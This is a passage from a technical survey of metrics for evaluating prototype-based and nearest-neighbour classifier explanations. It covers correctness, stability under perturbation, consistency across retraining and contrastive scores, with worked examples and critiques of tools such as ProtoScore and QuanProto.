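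Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) used it in *Tell me why* to compare four prototype networks, including their own, ProtoFM. ProtoFM adds a small trainable classifier to a vision foundation model, a large network already trained on a vast collection of images. The foundation model stays fixed, so training adjusts only about a million parameters.

To score a prototype explanation, the evaluator must convert it into an importance for each part. Turbé and colleagues spread each prototype's contribution to the class score over the image in proportion to how strongly each location matches the prototype. If a prototype contributes 6 points, with three quarters of its match on the beak and the rest on the wing, the beak gets 4.5 points and the wing 1.5. The correctness score compares these importances with the effect of removing parts one at a time. Completeness combines several tests of whether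 the explanation includes the parts that matter, and target sensitivity checks whether the explanation identifies the parts known to distinguish classes. In the table, 1 is the best possible score.

| Network | Correctness | Completeness | Target sensitivity | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| ProtoViT | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
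| ProtoFM | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

PIP-Net classified 99% of the birds correctly and its prototypes matched the same body parts very consistently, but it scored zero on target sensitivity. Its explanations used only two prototypes on average, which may have left some of the five parts with no importance. The result is compatible with QuanProto's, since a box can stay in place under noise without marking the part that distinguishes one species from another.

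ProtoFM has the highest mean, but ProtoViT scores slightly higher on correctness, the score that comes closest to measuring whether the highlighted region is what matched. The published mean also includes classification accuracy and a score for independence from the background, and all four networks score at least 0.94 on both. Averaging only the three explanation scores in the table lowers PIP-Net's mean from 0.64 to 0.40 and ProtoFM's from 0.92 to 0.88.

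These scores apply to the importance assigned to each part, not to a box a developer might draw for users. They also come from networks trained on generated images of birds with five marked parts. A developer who trains the same design on photographs still needs to run a deletion or outside-the-box test on that network, using the method that will draw the regions shown to users.

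## Scoring stability under small input changes

A stability test changes inputs slightly and compares the explanations before and after. For example, if a hospital replaces a scanner and the same patient's new scan gets the same diagnosis but a different set of similar cases, the doctor has reason to doubt both sets.

### Separating unstable explanations from changed decisions

The evaluator first chooses a perturbation. Nauta and Seifert point out that images may come from sources with slightly different characteristics, so changes in brightness or compression are natural choices for photographs. The evaluator can also add random noise to measure how often an explanation changes under ordinary disturbance, or search for the most damaging noise to find out how badly the explanation can fail.

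The evaluator then runs the classifier on the original and the changed input. In line with Nauta and Seifert's definition of stability, the evaluator discards pairs whose predictions differ, because different examples may be correct for different predictions. For the remaining pairs, the evaluator can check whether the nearest example is the same, count how many of the top k examples the two lists share, or measure how far a prototype has moved in rank or position.

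Leaving out the filter can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, noise changes the prediction for 100 of 1,000 inputs.

| Explanation method | Same explanation, all 1,000 inputs | Same explanation, 900 unchanged predictions | New explanation, 100 changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 86.0% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Method B | 90.5% | 90.0% | 5% |
| One fixed example for every input | 100% | 100% | 0% |
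| One stock example per class | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |

Method A is more stable than method B on the 900 inputs whose prediction stays the same. B scores higher over all inputs because it shows the same example even after the prediction has changed. Reporting the changed predictions separately also makes it possible to detect a method that always shows one fixed example. It does not detect a method that shows one fixed example per class, which scores perfectly in both of the last two columns, so a stability score needs to be paired with a correctness test.

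The filter makes models harder to compare, because a fragile model loses more inputs and the ones that remain are probably the easy ones. The evaluator should report the share of inputs each model keeps and compare models on the inputs they all keep. The model's response can also change a lot while the label stays the same, for example if the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.95 to 0.51. A limit on the change in class score would remove such cases.

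### How far an input can move before the example changes

For some classifiers, an evaluator can calculate a safe amount of input change without adding noise. The simplest is one that assigns each input the class of its nearest prototype.

Suppose the nearest prototype of the predicted class is at distance 2 from the input, and the nearest prototype of any other class is at distance 5. If the input moves by r, then by the triangle inequality its distance to the first prototype is at most 2 + r, and its distance to every prototype of another class is at least 5 − r. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as 2 + r < 5 − r, which holds for any shift smaller than (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5.

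If a second prototype of the predicted class lies at distance 2.1, the same calculation gives a guarantee of (2.1 − 2)/2 = 0.05 for the explanation, one-thirtieth of the guarantee for the decision. A shift between 0.05 and 1.5 cannot change the decision, but it may change the example that the user sees.

These are worst-case figures. With Euclidean distance, the shortest move that makes the input equally far from two prototypes is (d₂² − d₁²)/(2D), where d₁ and d₂ are its distances to them and D is the distance between them. For the two prototypes at distances 2 and 2.1, this is 0.05 if they lie on opposite sides of the input, 4.1 apart, but 0.41 if they are only 0.5 apart.

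The stability of a list of k neighbours depends on the gap in distance between neighbour k and neighbour k + 1. The lender's four cases were at Manhattan distances of 1, 2, 4 and 6, so no shift smaller than (6 − 4)/2 = 1 can change the list of three neighbours. This limit is exact here, because an application at (1, 2), one unit from the original, is equally far from R and S. Replacing R with S would turn the refusal into an approval.

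Part-prototype networks sum many weighted activations, so their margin also depends on the weights. In the royal penguin image, the second and third highest activations are 3 and 2, so the top-2 explanation cannot change if every activation moves by less than 0.5. The royal class leads 115 points to 47, a margin of 68. If every activation moves by t in the direction that reduces this margin most, the margin shrinks by 47t, so the decision cannot change for any t below 68/47, or about 1.45. Again, much smaller shifts can change the explanation than the decision.

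All these guarantees hold in the space where the classifier measures distance or similarity. For the lender, that is the space of application features, where a shift of 1 has a plain meaning. For a neural network, it is the latent space, and a change too faint to see in a photograph may move the latent vector a long way. The latent margin therefore guarantees nothing about pixel changes unless a developer can prove a limit on how much the encoder stretches them. If that limit is 100-fold, a latent margin of 1.5 guarantees that input changes below 0.015 will not change the decision.

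Certification means proving that no input change up to a given size can alter a prediction. Schlinge and colleagues credit Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann with a fast certification method for nearest-prototype classifiers, published in 2020. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives methods for computing the exact size of the smallest change that alters the prediction, and lower bounds on it. It covers several measures of size, including LPIPS, which is meant to reflect how different two images look to a person. Both papers certify only the decision, so an evaluator who wants a guarantee for the example shown has to repeat the calculation with the second-nearest prototype of any class, including the predicted one.

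### A score that depends on the units of the latent space

ProtoScore, the toolkit from Monke and colleagues, measures stability by experiment and calls it continuity. It adds Gaussian noise to every input, with a standard deviation of 5% of the average range of the values, and finds the nearest prototype before and after. The score is

CN = exp(−(1/N) Σ ‖pᵢ − pᵢ′‖),

where N is the number of inputs, pᵢ is the prototype nearest to input i, and pᵢ′ is the prototype nearest to its noisy copy. If no input switches prototype, the score is 1.

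If 20 of 1,000 inputs switch to a prototype 3 units away, the mean distance is 60/1,000 = 0.06 and the score is exp(−0.06) = 0.94. Multiplying every latent vector and every prototype by 10 doesn't change any input's nearest prototype or class. The same 20 inputs switch, but to a prototype 30 units away, so the mean distance rises to 0.6 and the score falls to 0.55.

Developers can change this scale without meaning to. Monke and colleagues compare two methods, MAP and MSP, whose latent spaces had 20 and 4 dimensions respectively on most datasets. Distances tend to grow with the number of dimensions. MAP's encoder also penalizes large latent values, which tends to shrink distances. A difference in score between the two methods could therefore come from the difference in scale.

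Before comparing models, an evaluator should check whether the code rescales the distances. Monke and colleagues describe the score as a normalised and inverted distance, but the only normalisation in their formula is the exponential. In their results, one MSP model for Wafer, a dataset of sensor readings from chip manufacturing, has a continuity of 0.23, which corresponds to a mean distance of 1.47. The same model scores 0.27 on the average distance between its four prototypes. By the triangle inequality, no two of four points with that average can be more than 0.54 apart, so switches between these prototypes cannot have a mean distance of 1.47. At least one of the two scores must involve a step missing from the formulas.

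Two simple measures avoid the problem. The share of inputs that switch prototype is 2% in the example at either scale. The mean distance moved, divided by the mean distance between prototypes, also stays the same when the latent space is scaled up.

The formula's second weakness is that it can give a perfect score of 1 to a model that shows the user the same example whatever the input. This happens if all the prototypes are identical, because every distance between them is 0. It also happens if the prototypes are distinct but one of them is the nearest for every input. The results for MSP models suggest that this is a problem in practice as well as in theory.

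| Dataset | Training epochs | Fidelity | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ECG200 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ECG200 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| ECG200 | 50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ECG200 | 200 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Wafer | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wafer | 10 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Wafer | 15 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Wafer | 30 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The models trained for a single epoch have perfect scores on both measures. A model that matched every recording with the same prototype and gave every recording the same class would also get perfect scores. An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether this happened, but can check by counting how many prototypes are the nearest for at least one input.

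ProtoScore also applies no filter. In a classifier that uses the nearest prototype, the decision can change only if the nearest prototype changes, so every changed decision lowers the continuity score. A low score may mean that the explanations, the classifier, or both are unstable.

### Moving a bird's head to its stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with noise designed to mislead it. They took a correctly classified bird photograph and one of its most activated prototypes, for example a head that the network had matched to the bird's head. A search program then altered the pixels in 40 small steps, raising the prototype's similarity at another location and lowering it at the original one. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

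In the published examples, the network still classified the noisy photograph correctly, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before. Because the prediction did not change, these examples pass the filter and count as unstable explanations.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works by running the search on 200 photographs that each network had classified correctly. They tried the five most activated prototypes for each photograph and counted a success if the new location had the higher similarity for at least one of them. The search succeeded for 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training on similar noise reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy considerably.

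Five attempts per photograph make success much more likely. If attempts were independent and each worked 65% of the time, at least one of the five would work for 99.5% of photographs. A rate of 41% per attempt would be enough for 93%. The new location could be any other place on the grid, including the one next to the original. An evaluator who repeats the test should report the rate per prototype and the distance moved, and check that the noise hasn't changed the prediction.

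The experiment shows that a margin in latent space guarantees little about stability when pixels change. Because it searches for the worst case, it does not measure how often ordinary camera noise would move a match.

### Compression that changes the decision as well

In their second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used a more realistic disturbance, JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint marks. They compressed all training photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species at a low quality setting and left those of the other 100 unchanged. This could happen by accident if a developer collected photographs from two sources.

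They then took compressed test photographs of the compressed species, kept those that the network classified correctly, and recorded the activation of the top prototype. When they gave the network the uncompressed version of each photograph, which looks almost the same to a person, that activation dropped sharply. The order of the prototypes also changed, so the network was not simply scaling down every similarity.

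As a stability test, this result is weaker than it seems, because many of the decisions changed too.

| Encoder | Accuracy, compressed as in training | Accuracy, no compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the 100 uncompressed species are identical in the two test sets, so the whole loss in accuracy comes from the other 100 species. If each half of the species has about the same number of photographs, accuracy on the compressed half fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. The network's prediction must have changed to a different species for most of these photographs, and a sparrow prototype ought to lose activation when the network no longer predicts a sparrow. Filtering out these cases would have left a much smaller test.

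The experiment is better evidence of a different problem, which is that the explanations don't show which features the network's similarity scores depend on. The network was relying on the compression marks, but a user can't tell this from a picture of one bird's head beside another. This problem would remain even if the explanations were perfectly stable.

Hoffmann and colleagues also trained networks on photographs that each had a 50% chance of being compressed. The accuracy of these networks with and without compression differed by less than 2 points. In the photographs they plotted, the activations of the top prototypes were much steadier, though not identical. Because the accuracy gap was so small, most predictions probably stayed the same, so the remaining differences in activation are more likely to be real instability.

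### Checking whether a prototype stays on the same body part

Activations can change without visibly affecting the explanation, so another approach is to check whether a prototype still points to the same part of the bird. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposed two scores that use the 15 body parts marked in the bird photographs.

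For each prototype and photograph, the program stretches the similarity grid over the image, places a 72-by-72-pixel box around the highest point, and lists which of the 15 marked parts fall inside it. A prototype counts as consistent if its box contains the same part in at least 80% of the test photographs of its species. The consistency score is the share of prototypes that meet this threshold. For example, a prototype whose box contains the beak in 27 of 30 photographs is consistent.

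The stability score is the share of photographs whose list stays the same when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is added, averaged over all prototypes. The table gives the results for networks with a ResNet-34 encoder. The last row shows a network that Huang and colleagues designed to do well on these properties.

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% |
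| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6% | 72.1% |

ProtoPNet's consistency score of 15.1% means that about 300 of its 2,000 prototypes each reliably point to a single body part. The stability ranking depends on the encoder. With VGG-19, every network except ProtoTree has a stability score between 58.2% and 63.5%, and ProtoPNet scores higher than TesNet.

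ProtoPNet's stability is 53.8%, but the other 46.2% can include small shifts as well as jumps across the bird. A match counts as stable only if the box contains exactly the same parts before and after the input changes, so one extra part at the edge of the box counts as much as a move from head to tail. If the highest similarity moves by one position on the 7 by 7 grid, the box moves by about 32 pixels and 44% of its area is new. The score also does not account for changed predictions.

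ProtoTree's low scores may be partly due to how the program places the box, since stretching the grid locates this network's matches poorly. Nauta and Seifert describe a different test in which ProtoTree did much better. Cropping and rotating photographs led ProtoPNet to find different prototypes, some from other species, while ProtoTree's path through its decision tree did not change. The two results are compatible because the path can stay the same even if each match moves to another place in the photograph.

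A large enough box also raises both scores, as it does in the tests with noise outside the box. If the box covers the whole photograph, it contains every visible part before and after the noise, so stability is 100%. Consistency is also 100% as long as each species has one part that is visible in at least 80% of its photographs. This follows from the definitions, but the scores need not rise steadily with box size, because a slightly larger box may have more parts near its edge. Huang and colleagues used the same box size for every network, about a tenth of the area of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Scores from studies with different box sizes are not comparable.

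An empty box also gets perfect stability. If a prototype matches the sky before and after the noise, both lists are empty and therefore identical. The consistency score detects this case, which is a good reason to report both scores.

Later work has used the scores to rank new designs. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports gains over earlier networks of 3.8 to 9.4 points in consistency and 11 to 23.7 points in stability across four encoders. It used three prototypes per class and reports that using more would have increased its gains. Both scores are averages over prototypes, though, so the number of prototypes generally affects them. For example, deleting ProtoPNet's 1,700 inconsistent prototypes would raise its consistency to 100% without improving the remaining ones.

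Turbé and colleagues object that a fixed box around a marked point does not reflect the model's decision process. They recalculated both scores on FunnyBirds, using its exact part outlines. They count a part as matched if the prototype's contribution to the class score, multiplied by the strength of the match, exceeds 0.1 anywhere inside the part's outline.

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
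| PIP-Net | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| ProtoViT | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| ProtoFM | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Stability hardly distinguishes the networks any more, and PIP-Net is perfect on both scores despite its zero for target sensitivity.

ProtoViT's consistency of 0.00 is odd alongside its stability of 0.98. Turbé and colleagues attribute the zero to prototypes that match different parts in different images, but the threshold could be another reason. ProtoViT spreads each decision over an average of 504 prototypes, and if few of them contribute more than 0.1, most of the lists are empty. Empty lists produce a consistency of zero and a stability of one. Publishing the share of prototypes with an empty list would show whether the threshold is responsible.

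### Steadier prototype ranks without steadier decisions

QuanProto, the library from Schlinge and colleagues, reports changes in the decision alongside changes in the explanation. It applies seven mild changes to a photograph at once. It raises brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5%, shifts the hue slightly, and adds 5% noise, light JPEG compression and a small blur. It then tracks the five most activated prototypes.

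The prototype rank change (PRC) is |r′ − r|, where r and r′ are a prototype's positions in the ranking of all activations before and after the input change. The classification rank change (CRC) is the same calculation for the predicted class in the ranking of class scores, so it is 0 when the prediction stays the same. The classification activation change (CAC) is 1 − Σ min(s, s′) / Σ max(s, s′), where s and s′ are a class's scores before and after the change and each sum runs over all classes.

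The royal penguin image shows how these measures can differ. If the activation of the emperor neck patch falls from 3 to 1.9, it drops below the royal crests' activation of 2, and both prototypes have a PRC of 1. The emperor score falls from 47 to 36 while the royal score stays at 115, so CAC is 1 − (115 + 36)/(115 + 47) = 0.07 and CRC is 0. The order of the prototypes in the explanation changes, but the decision becomes safer because royal's lead over emperor grows from 68 to 79.

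The prediction can also change while every PRC stays at 0. The emperor image had activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, and emperor won by 137 points to 115. If the emperor beak falls to 4.8 and the neck patch to 5.8, all five prototypes keep their ranks, so every PRC is 0. But emperor now loses by 113 points to 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin.

Schlinge and colleagues found a similar gap in trained networks. Pruning ProtoPNet, which removes prototypes that seem to show the background, made the prototype ranks slightly steadier on birds and cars but did not improve the two measures of the decision. In ProtoPool, too, better rank stability did not necessarily come with steadier classifications. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this to the complex way many prototypes interact during classification. Active prototypes outside the top five can change the class scores without affecting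 the ranks the test measures.

PIP-Net had the most stable locations and activations, but its prototype ranks still fluctuated. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that this is because its top five activations are very close together, since none can exceed 1. If two prototypes have activations of 0.98 and 0.97, a change of 0.02 can swap their ranks. In such cases rank change exaggerates the instability, and relative activation change can understate it for other designs, so an evaluator should report both.

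ProtoPool's highest similarity often moved to another place on the grid while the overall pattern of similarities stayed much the same. This happens when several patches match a prototype almost equally well. A heat map of all the similarities would then be steadier than a single box marking the highest one.

These comparisons are limited because Schlinge and colleagues again published only charts with rescaled axes, and because they trained every network on photographs with similar changes in colour and brightness. Those changes particularly suit PIP-Net, which trains on paired views, so its lead may not extend to disturbances absent from training, such as a new camera angle.

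### Agreement across retrained models

An explanation can be stable for one trained model and still depend on chance during training. Nauta and Seifert list several sources of chance, including the starting weights, the order of the training data, random changes to the images, and the software and hardware. If two training runs produce models that make the same predictions but show different examples, a developer should be careful about concluding from one run that, say, the head distinguishes a species. Both explanations may be correct, because each describes a different model.

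Latent vectors from different networks are not directly comparable, because two networks can learn the same similarities with their latent axes in a different order, and identical prototypes may then have completely different coordinates. ProtoScore therefore turns each new model's prototypes back into inputs with that model's own decoder, passes them through the original model's encoder, and measures their distance from the original prototypes in the same clusters. The score is exp(−mean distance), averaged over all prototypes and all new models. Monke and colleagues call this consistency, but it is unrelated to Huang and colleagues' score of the same name.

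On ECG200, this score rose from 0.28 to 0.46 for MAP as training went from 3 to 250 epochs, and from 0.37 to 0.60 for MSP between 1 and 200 epochs. On Wafer, it rose from 0.28 to 0.79 for MAP. Longer training seems to bring the runs closer together, but the scores depend on the scale of the latent space, as continuity does, and include any decoder error. An evaluator can estimate that error by treating the original model as one of its own retrained copies, since any distance above zero then comes from decoding and encoding rather than disagreement between runs.

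For image networks, Nauta and Seifert cite an analysis of ProtoPool that found negligible differences between runs in how classes share prototypes. This is a weak form of agreement, because the pattern of sharing could be the same in two runs even if one run's prototypes showed heads and the other's showed tails.

A more direct test compares the explanations users would see. The evaluator gives the same photograph to two trained models, keeps it only if both predict the same class, and counts the training images that appear in both explanations. The evaluator should then compare this count with the overlap expected by chance. If a species has 30 training photographs and each model takes its ten prototypes from ten of them at random, two models will share 3.3 photographs on average, so an overlap of three or four is not evidence of agreement. A low overlap doesn't prove disagreement either,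 because the models may use the same body part, such as the beak, from photographs of different birds. Comparing the body parts in the highlighted regions would distinguish this case from one in which the models rely on different features.

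## Scoring contrast against alternative classes

Researchers use "contrast" in three senses, so a contrast score may measure whether a model's prototypes lie far apart, whether explanations for different classes differ, or whether an explanation shows why the model chose one class over another. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) illustrates the third sense with a network that labels an object a teapot rather than a vase. Mentioning the spout may explain that choice, even if it does not completely explain what makes the object a teapot.

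The answer to a "why" question depends on the alternative the user has in mind, called the foil, which often goes unstated. As *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) points out, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why nobody else opened it.

Nauta and Seifert consider part-prototype networks contrastive by design, because a different classification must come from different reasoning and so has a different explanation. That holds for the full list of activations and weights, but not for a top-k display, which can show the same royal beak for both species of penguin. Evaluators may also overlook contrast, which is not among the seven criteria that Dembinsky and colleagues use to classify explanation metrics.

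### Distances between prototypes

ProtoScore measures contrast as the average Euclidean distance between prototypes in latent space:

CT = (1/(M(M − 1))) Σ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖,

where M is the number of prototypes and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prototypes. The formula does not use class labels. Suppose four prototypes lie on a line at 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6. Four of the six pairs are 0.6 apart and the other two are 0 apart, so the score is 0.40. If the first two prototypes belong to class A and the others to class B, the classes are well separated. If each class has one prototype at 0 and one at 0.6, every prototype of A is identical to a prototype of B, but the score is still 0.40.

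Monke and colleagues state that all their metrics range from 0 to 1, but this formula does not limit the average distance to 1. The score also depends on the units of the latent space, as their continuity score does.

Their results suggest that the score can change even when the classifier does not. For the MAP method on the ECG200 heartbeats, contrast fell from 0.43 to 0.30 as training went from 3 to 250 epochs, while fidelity rose from 0.69 to 0.88. On FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings, contrast rose from 0.44 to 0.56, while fidelity stayed between 0.47 and 0.54, about chance level for two classes. MAP trains its classifier separately from the autoencoder that produces the latent space. Within each dataset, all five models have the same classifier loss, so probably only the autoencoder changed.

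QuanProto uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Its between-class score is the average distance between prototypes of different classes, and its within-class score is the average between prototypes of the same class. Higher scores count as better for both, even within a class, because prototypes of one class should show different parts of the object. Some networks do not assign prototypes to classes, so Schlinge and colleagues assign the five most activated prototypes for each test image to that image's true class.

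Suppose class A has prototypes (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and class B has (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The within-class cosine distance is 0.20 for both classes. The four distances between the classes are 1, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.04, which average 0.46. This average is more than twice the within-class distance, even though the second prototypes of the two classes are almost identical. Reporting each prototype's distance to the nearest prototype of another class would reveal such pairs.

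The between-class score also does not directly penalise prototypes shared between classes. For each class, it compares the prototypes in that class's set with those outside the set, so a prototype shared by two classes is never compared with itself. That comparison would give a distance of zero and lower the score.

Cosine distance may not match the distance the network uses. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a cosine distance of 0 but a squared Euclidean distance of 8. ProtoPNet would give this pair a similarity of 0.12, compared with about 9.2 for an exact match. A low cosine distance between two prototypes is therefore weak evidence that ProtoPNet would score them as similar.

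Nauta and Seifert recommend also checking where prototypes match, since a red beak and a long tail should be in different places. QuanProto measures the distance on the grid between the locations where two prototypes have their highest similarity. This helps find redundant prototypes within a class. Between classes, however, a low location score isn't necessarily a fault, because two gull species might differ only in beak colour, and the evidence for each would then be in the same place.

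### Whether an explanation identifies the class

QuanProto's entropy score measures how selectively a prototype responds. The program divides the prototype's activations on all test images by the highest one and sorts them into ten bins. If hᵤ is the share of images in bin u, the entropy is −Σ hᵤ log hᵤ, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a prototype that responds strongly to 0.5% of images and hardly at all to the rest has an entropy of 0.03, compared with 2.30 for one whose activations are spread evenly over all ten bins.

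A prototype with the same activation for every image has an entropy of 0, the best possible score, even though it cannot distinguish classes. The score doesn't use class labels, so a prototype that responds to a random 0.5% of images scores as well as one that responds only to one species. An evaluator could detect both problems by comparing each prototype's average activation for its own class with its average for other classes.

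Another test is whether an outside model can recover the class from the explanation. Nauta and Seifert suggest training a simple classifier on a table of prototype activations, or giving the prototype patches to a separate neural network. High accuracy would show that the explanation contains information about the class.

ProtoPNet's last layer is linear, so an outside linear classifier given all the activations could reproduce every prediction. The test is more informative if the outside model receives only the top-k explanation that users see. The evaluator should also compare the outside model's answers with the network's predictions rather than the true labels. If the network is 80% accurate, an outside model that recovered every prediction would be only 80% accurate against the true labels.

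Nauta and Seifert also report a small study in which people correctly guessed the class from a set of prototypes 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. This was expected, because each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one class, while classes share prototypes in ProtoTree. A stock photograph of the predicted class would pass this test, as it would the identical class test.

Schlinge and colleagues found that ProtoPNet had low distances between prototypes and between patch vectors, poor separation of locations, and relatively high entropy. They conclude that its encoder mainly captures general shapes and colours. ProtoPool was similar. Its latent space was even more compressed, although its between-class distances were slightly higher than ProtoPNet's on the dataset with ten kinds of animal. PIP-Net had the highest distances between patch vectors, nearly perfect separation of locations,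 and the best entropy. The prototype distances do not apply to PIP-Net because it has no prototype vectors. These results, too, appear only in a chart with rescaled axes.

PIP-Net's design probably accounts for part of its lead, because training encourages each patch to match only one prototype. Suppose one patch has similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to three prototypes and another has 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Their cosine distance is 0.99, even if both patches come from the same bird. The score shows that the patches match different prototypes, but not that those prototypes distinguish species. None of QuanProto's contrast measures uses the last-layer weights, so they cannot show why one class scored higher than another.

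### Splitting the winning margin

In a part-prototype network, an evaluator can calculate exactly how much each prototype contributed to the winning margin. If prototype j has activation aⱼ and weights wⱼA and wⱼB for classes A and B, A's margin over B is

Σ (wⱼA − wⱼB) aⱼ.

Each term is one prototype's contribution. The table shows an invented network with one prototype that both classes share and one prototype unique to each class.

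| Prototype | Activation | Weight for A | Weight for B | Points for A | Points for B | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 6 | 1 | 0.95 | 6 | 5.7 | +0.3 |
| A only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| B only | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | | 8 | 7.2 | +0.8 |

A top-1 explanation would show the shared prototype, which supplies 6 of A's 8 points but only 0.3 of A's 0.8-point margin over B, so it explains little of why A beat B. If the shared prototype's activation fell to zero, A would still win by 2 points to 1.5. Without the A-only prototype, B would win by 7.2 to 6.

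Deletion tests can make the same mistake if they track only the predicted class's score. Deleting the shared prototype lowers A's score by 6, while deleting the A-only prototype lowers it by 2. If the test tracks the margin instead, the margin falls by 0.3 and 2 respectively, which reverses the ranking.

Another reason to prefer the margin is that a prototype's share of a class score depends partly on an arbitrary choice of weights. Adding 1 to the shared prototype's weight for every class raises every class score by 6, which changes no prediction or class probability. A's score becomes 14, and the shared prototype now supplies 12 of those points, or 86% instead of 75%, but its contribution to the margin is still 0.3.

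An evaluator could score a display by adding up the absolute values of the contributions it shows and dividing by the total for all prototypes. The total here is 3.8, so the shared prototype alone scores 0.08, the A-only prototype alone scores 0.53, and the two class-specific prototypes together score 0.92. The display should also show the sign of each contribution, since the B-only prototype is evidence against the decision.

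This score applies to one rival class at a time. Suppose class C gives the shared prototype no weight and gets 3 points from a prototype of its own. A beats C by 5 points, and the shared prototype contributes +6 to that margin. Showing the shared prototype is therefore a good answer to "why not C?" but a poor answer to "why not B?". The class with the second-highest score is a sensible default rival, but users should be able to choose another.

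One can also use the margin to answer "what if?" questions, which Nauta and Seifert see as a strength of prototype networks. B would win if its own prototype's activation rose from 1.5 to above 2.3, or if the A-only prototype's activation fell from 2 to below 1.2. The margin doesn't show whether a real photograph could produce either change.

Researchers who study contrastive explanations do not always score the contrast itself. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) explain both single classes and the choice between two. In one test, they used the explanation for a class to select six image crops that the network did not assign to that class, then combined them into a new image. A ResNet-50 network assigned the new image to the intended class for 710 of 1,000 classes. This is good evidence that the explanations identify features the network uses,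 but it tests only the explanation of a single class. To test a contrast, an evaluator could select crops that favour class A over class B and check whether the margin between the two grows.

### The nearest example of another class

Post-hoc neighbours have no class weights to compare, but a developer can show the closest training case from another class, called the nearest unlike neighbour. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites research in which examples near a class boundary were often more informative than those closest to the input.

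The developer has to decide whether "another class" refers to the recorded label or the model's prediction. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the nearest training case whose recorded label differs from the prediction, because a training case is always realistic. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a method that requires the model to predict a different class for the case.

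The two definitions can select different cases. With k = 3 and Manhattan distance, the lender refuses the application at (1, 1). The table gives the same classifier's decision on a new application identical to each stored case.

| Stored case | Distance from the application | Recorded decision | Classifier's decision at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| P at (2, 1) | 1 | Approved | Refuse |
| Q at (1, 3) | 2 | Refused | Approve |
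| R at (5, 1) | 4 | Refused | Approve |
| S at (4, 4) | 6 | Approved | Refuse |

The nearest unlike neighbour is P using recorded labels and Q using predicted labels. An applicant who saw P might raise the first feature from 1 to 2 and apply again, but the classifier would still refuse. Copying Q would lead to approval, but the lender is recorded as having refused Q, so Q is a confusing example of a successful application. This classifier is an extreme case because it disagrees with all four records. In practice, the definitions differ only near training cases that the model misclassifies. Requiring both labels to differ from the prediction for the input would avoid the problem, although sometimes no case would qualify.

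CONFETTI, a method for data with several time series, uses the predicted label and adds a confidence threshold. According to *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2025), it returns no neighbour if the classifier is not confident enough about any candidate. If the lender treated the share of votes as confidence and set a threshold of 0.7, Q would fail with two votes out of three. Once CONFETTI has a neighbour, it copies a stretch of the neighbour's series into the input and tries other stretches until the classifier is confident of the new class. This shows the user which part of the neighbour was enough to change the decision.

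### The closest counterfactual

A counterfactual is an input that the classifier assigns to a different class, and it need not be a stored case. For k-NN with Euclidean distance, Barceló and colleagues find the closest counterfactual by searching the same kind of regions as in their sufficiency check. The search time again grows quickly with k, and they give evidence that this growth is unavoidable. With Manhattan or Hamming distance, even checking whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is NP-complete.

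With k = 1 and Euclidean distance, the lender approves the application at (1, 1). The table compares three ways to reach a refusal. The last two points lie on the boundary between P and Q, so even a tiny step further towards Q leads to a refusal.

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q at (1, 3), the nearest unlike neighbour | 1 | 2 | 2 |
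| Boundary point (1, 1.75) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Boundary point (0.7, 1.6) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

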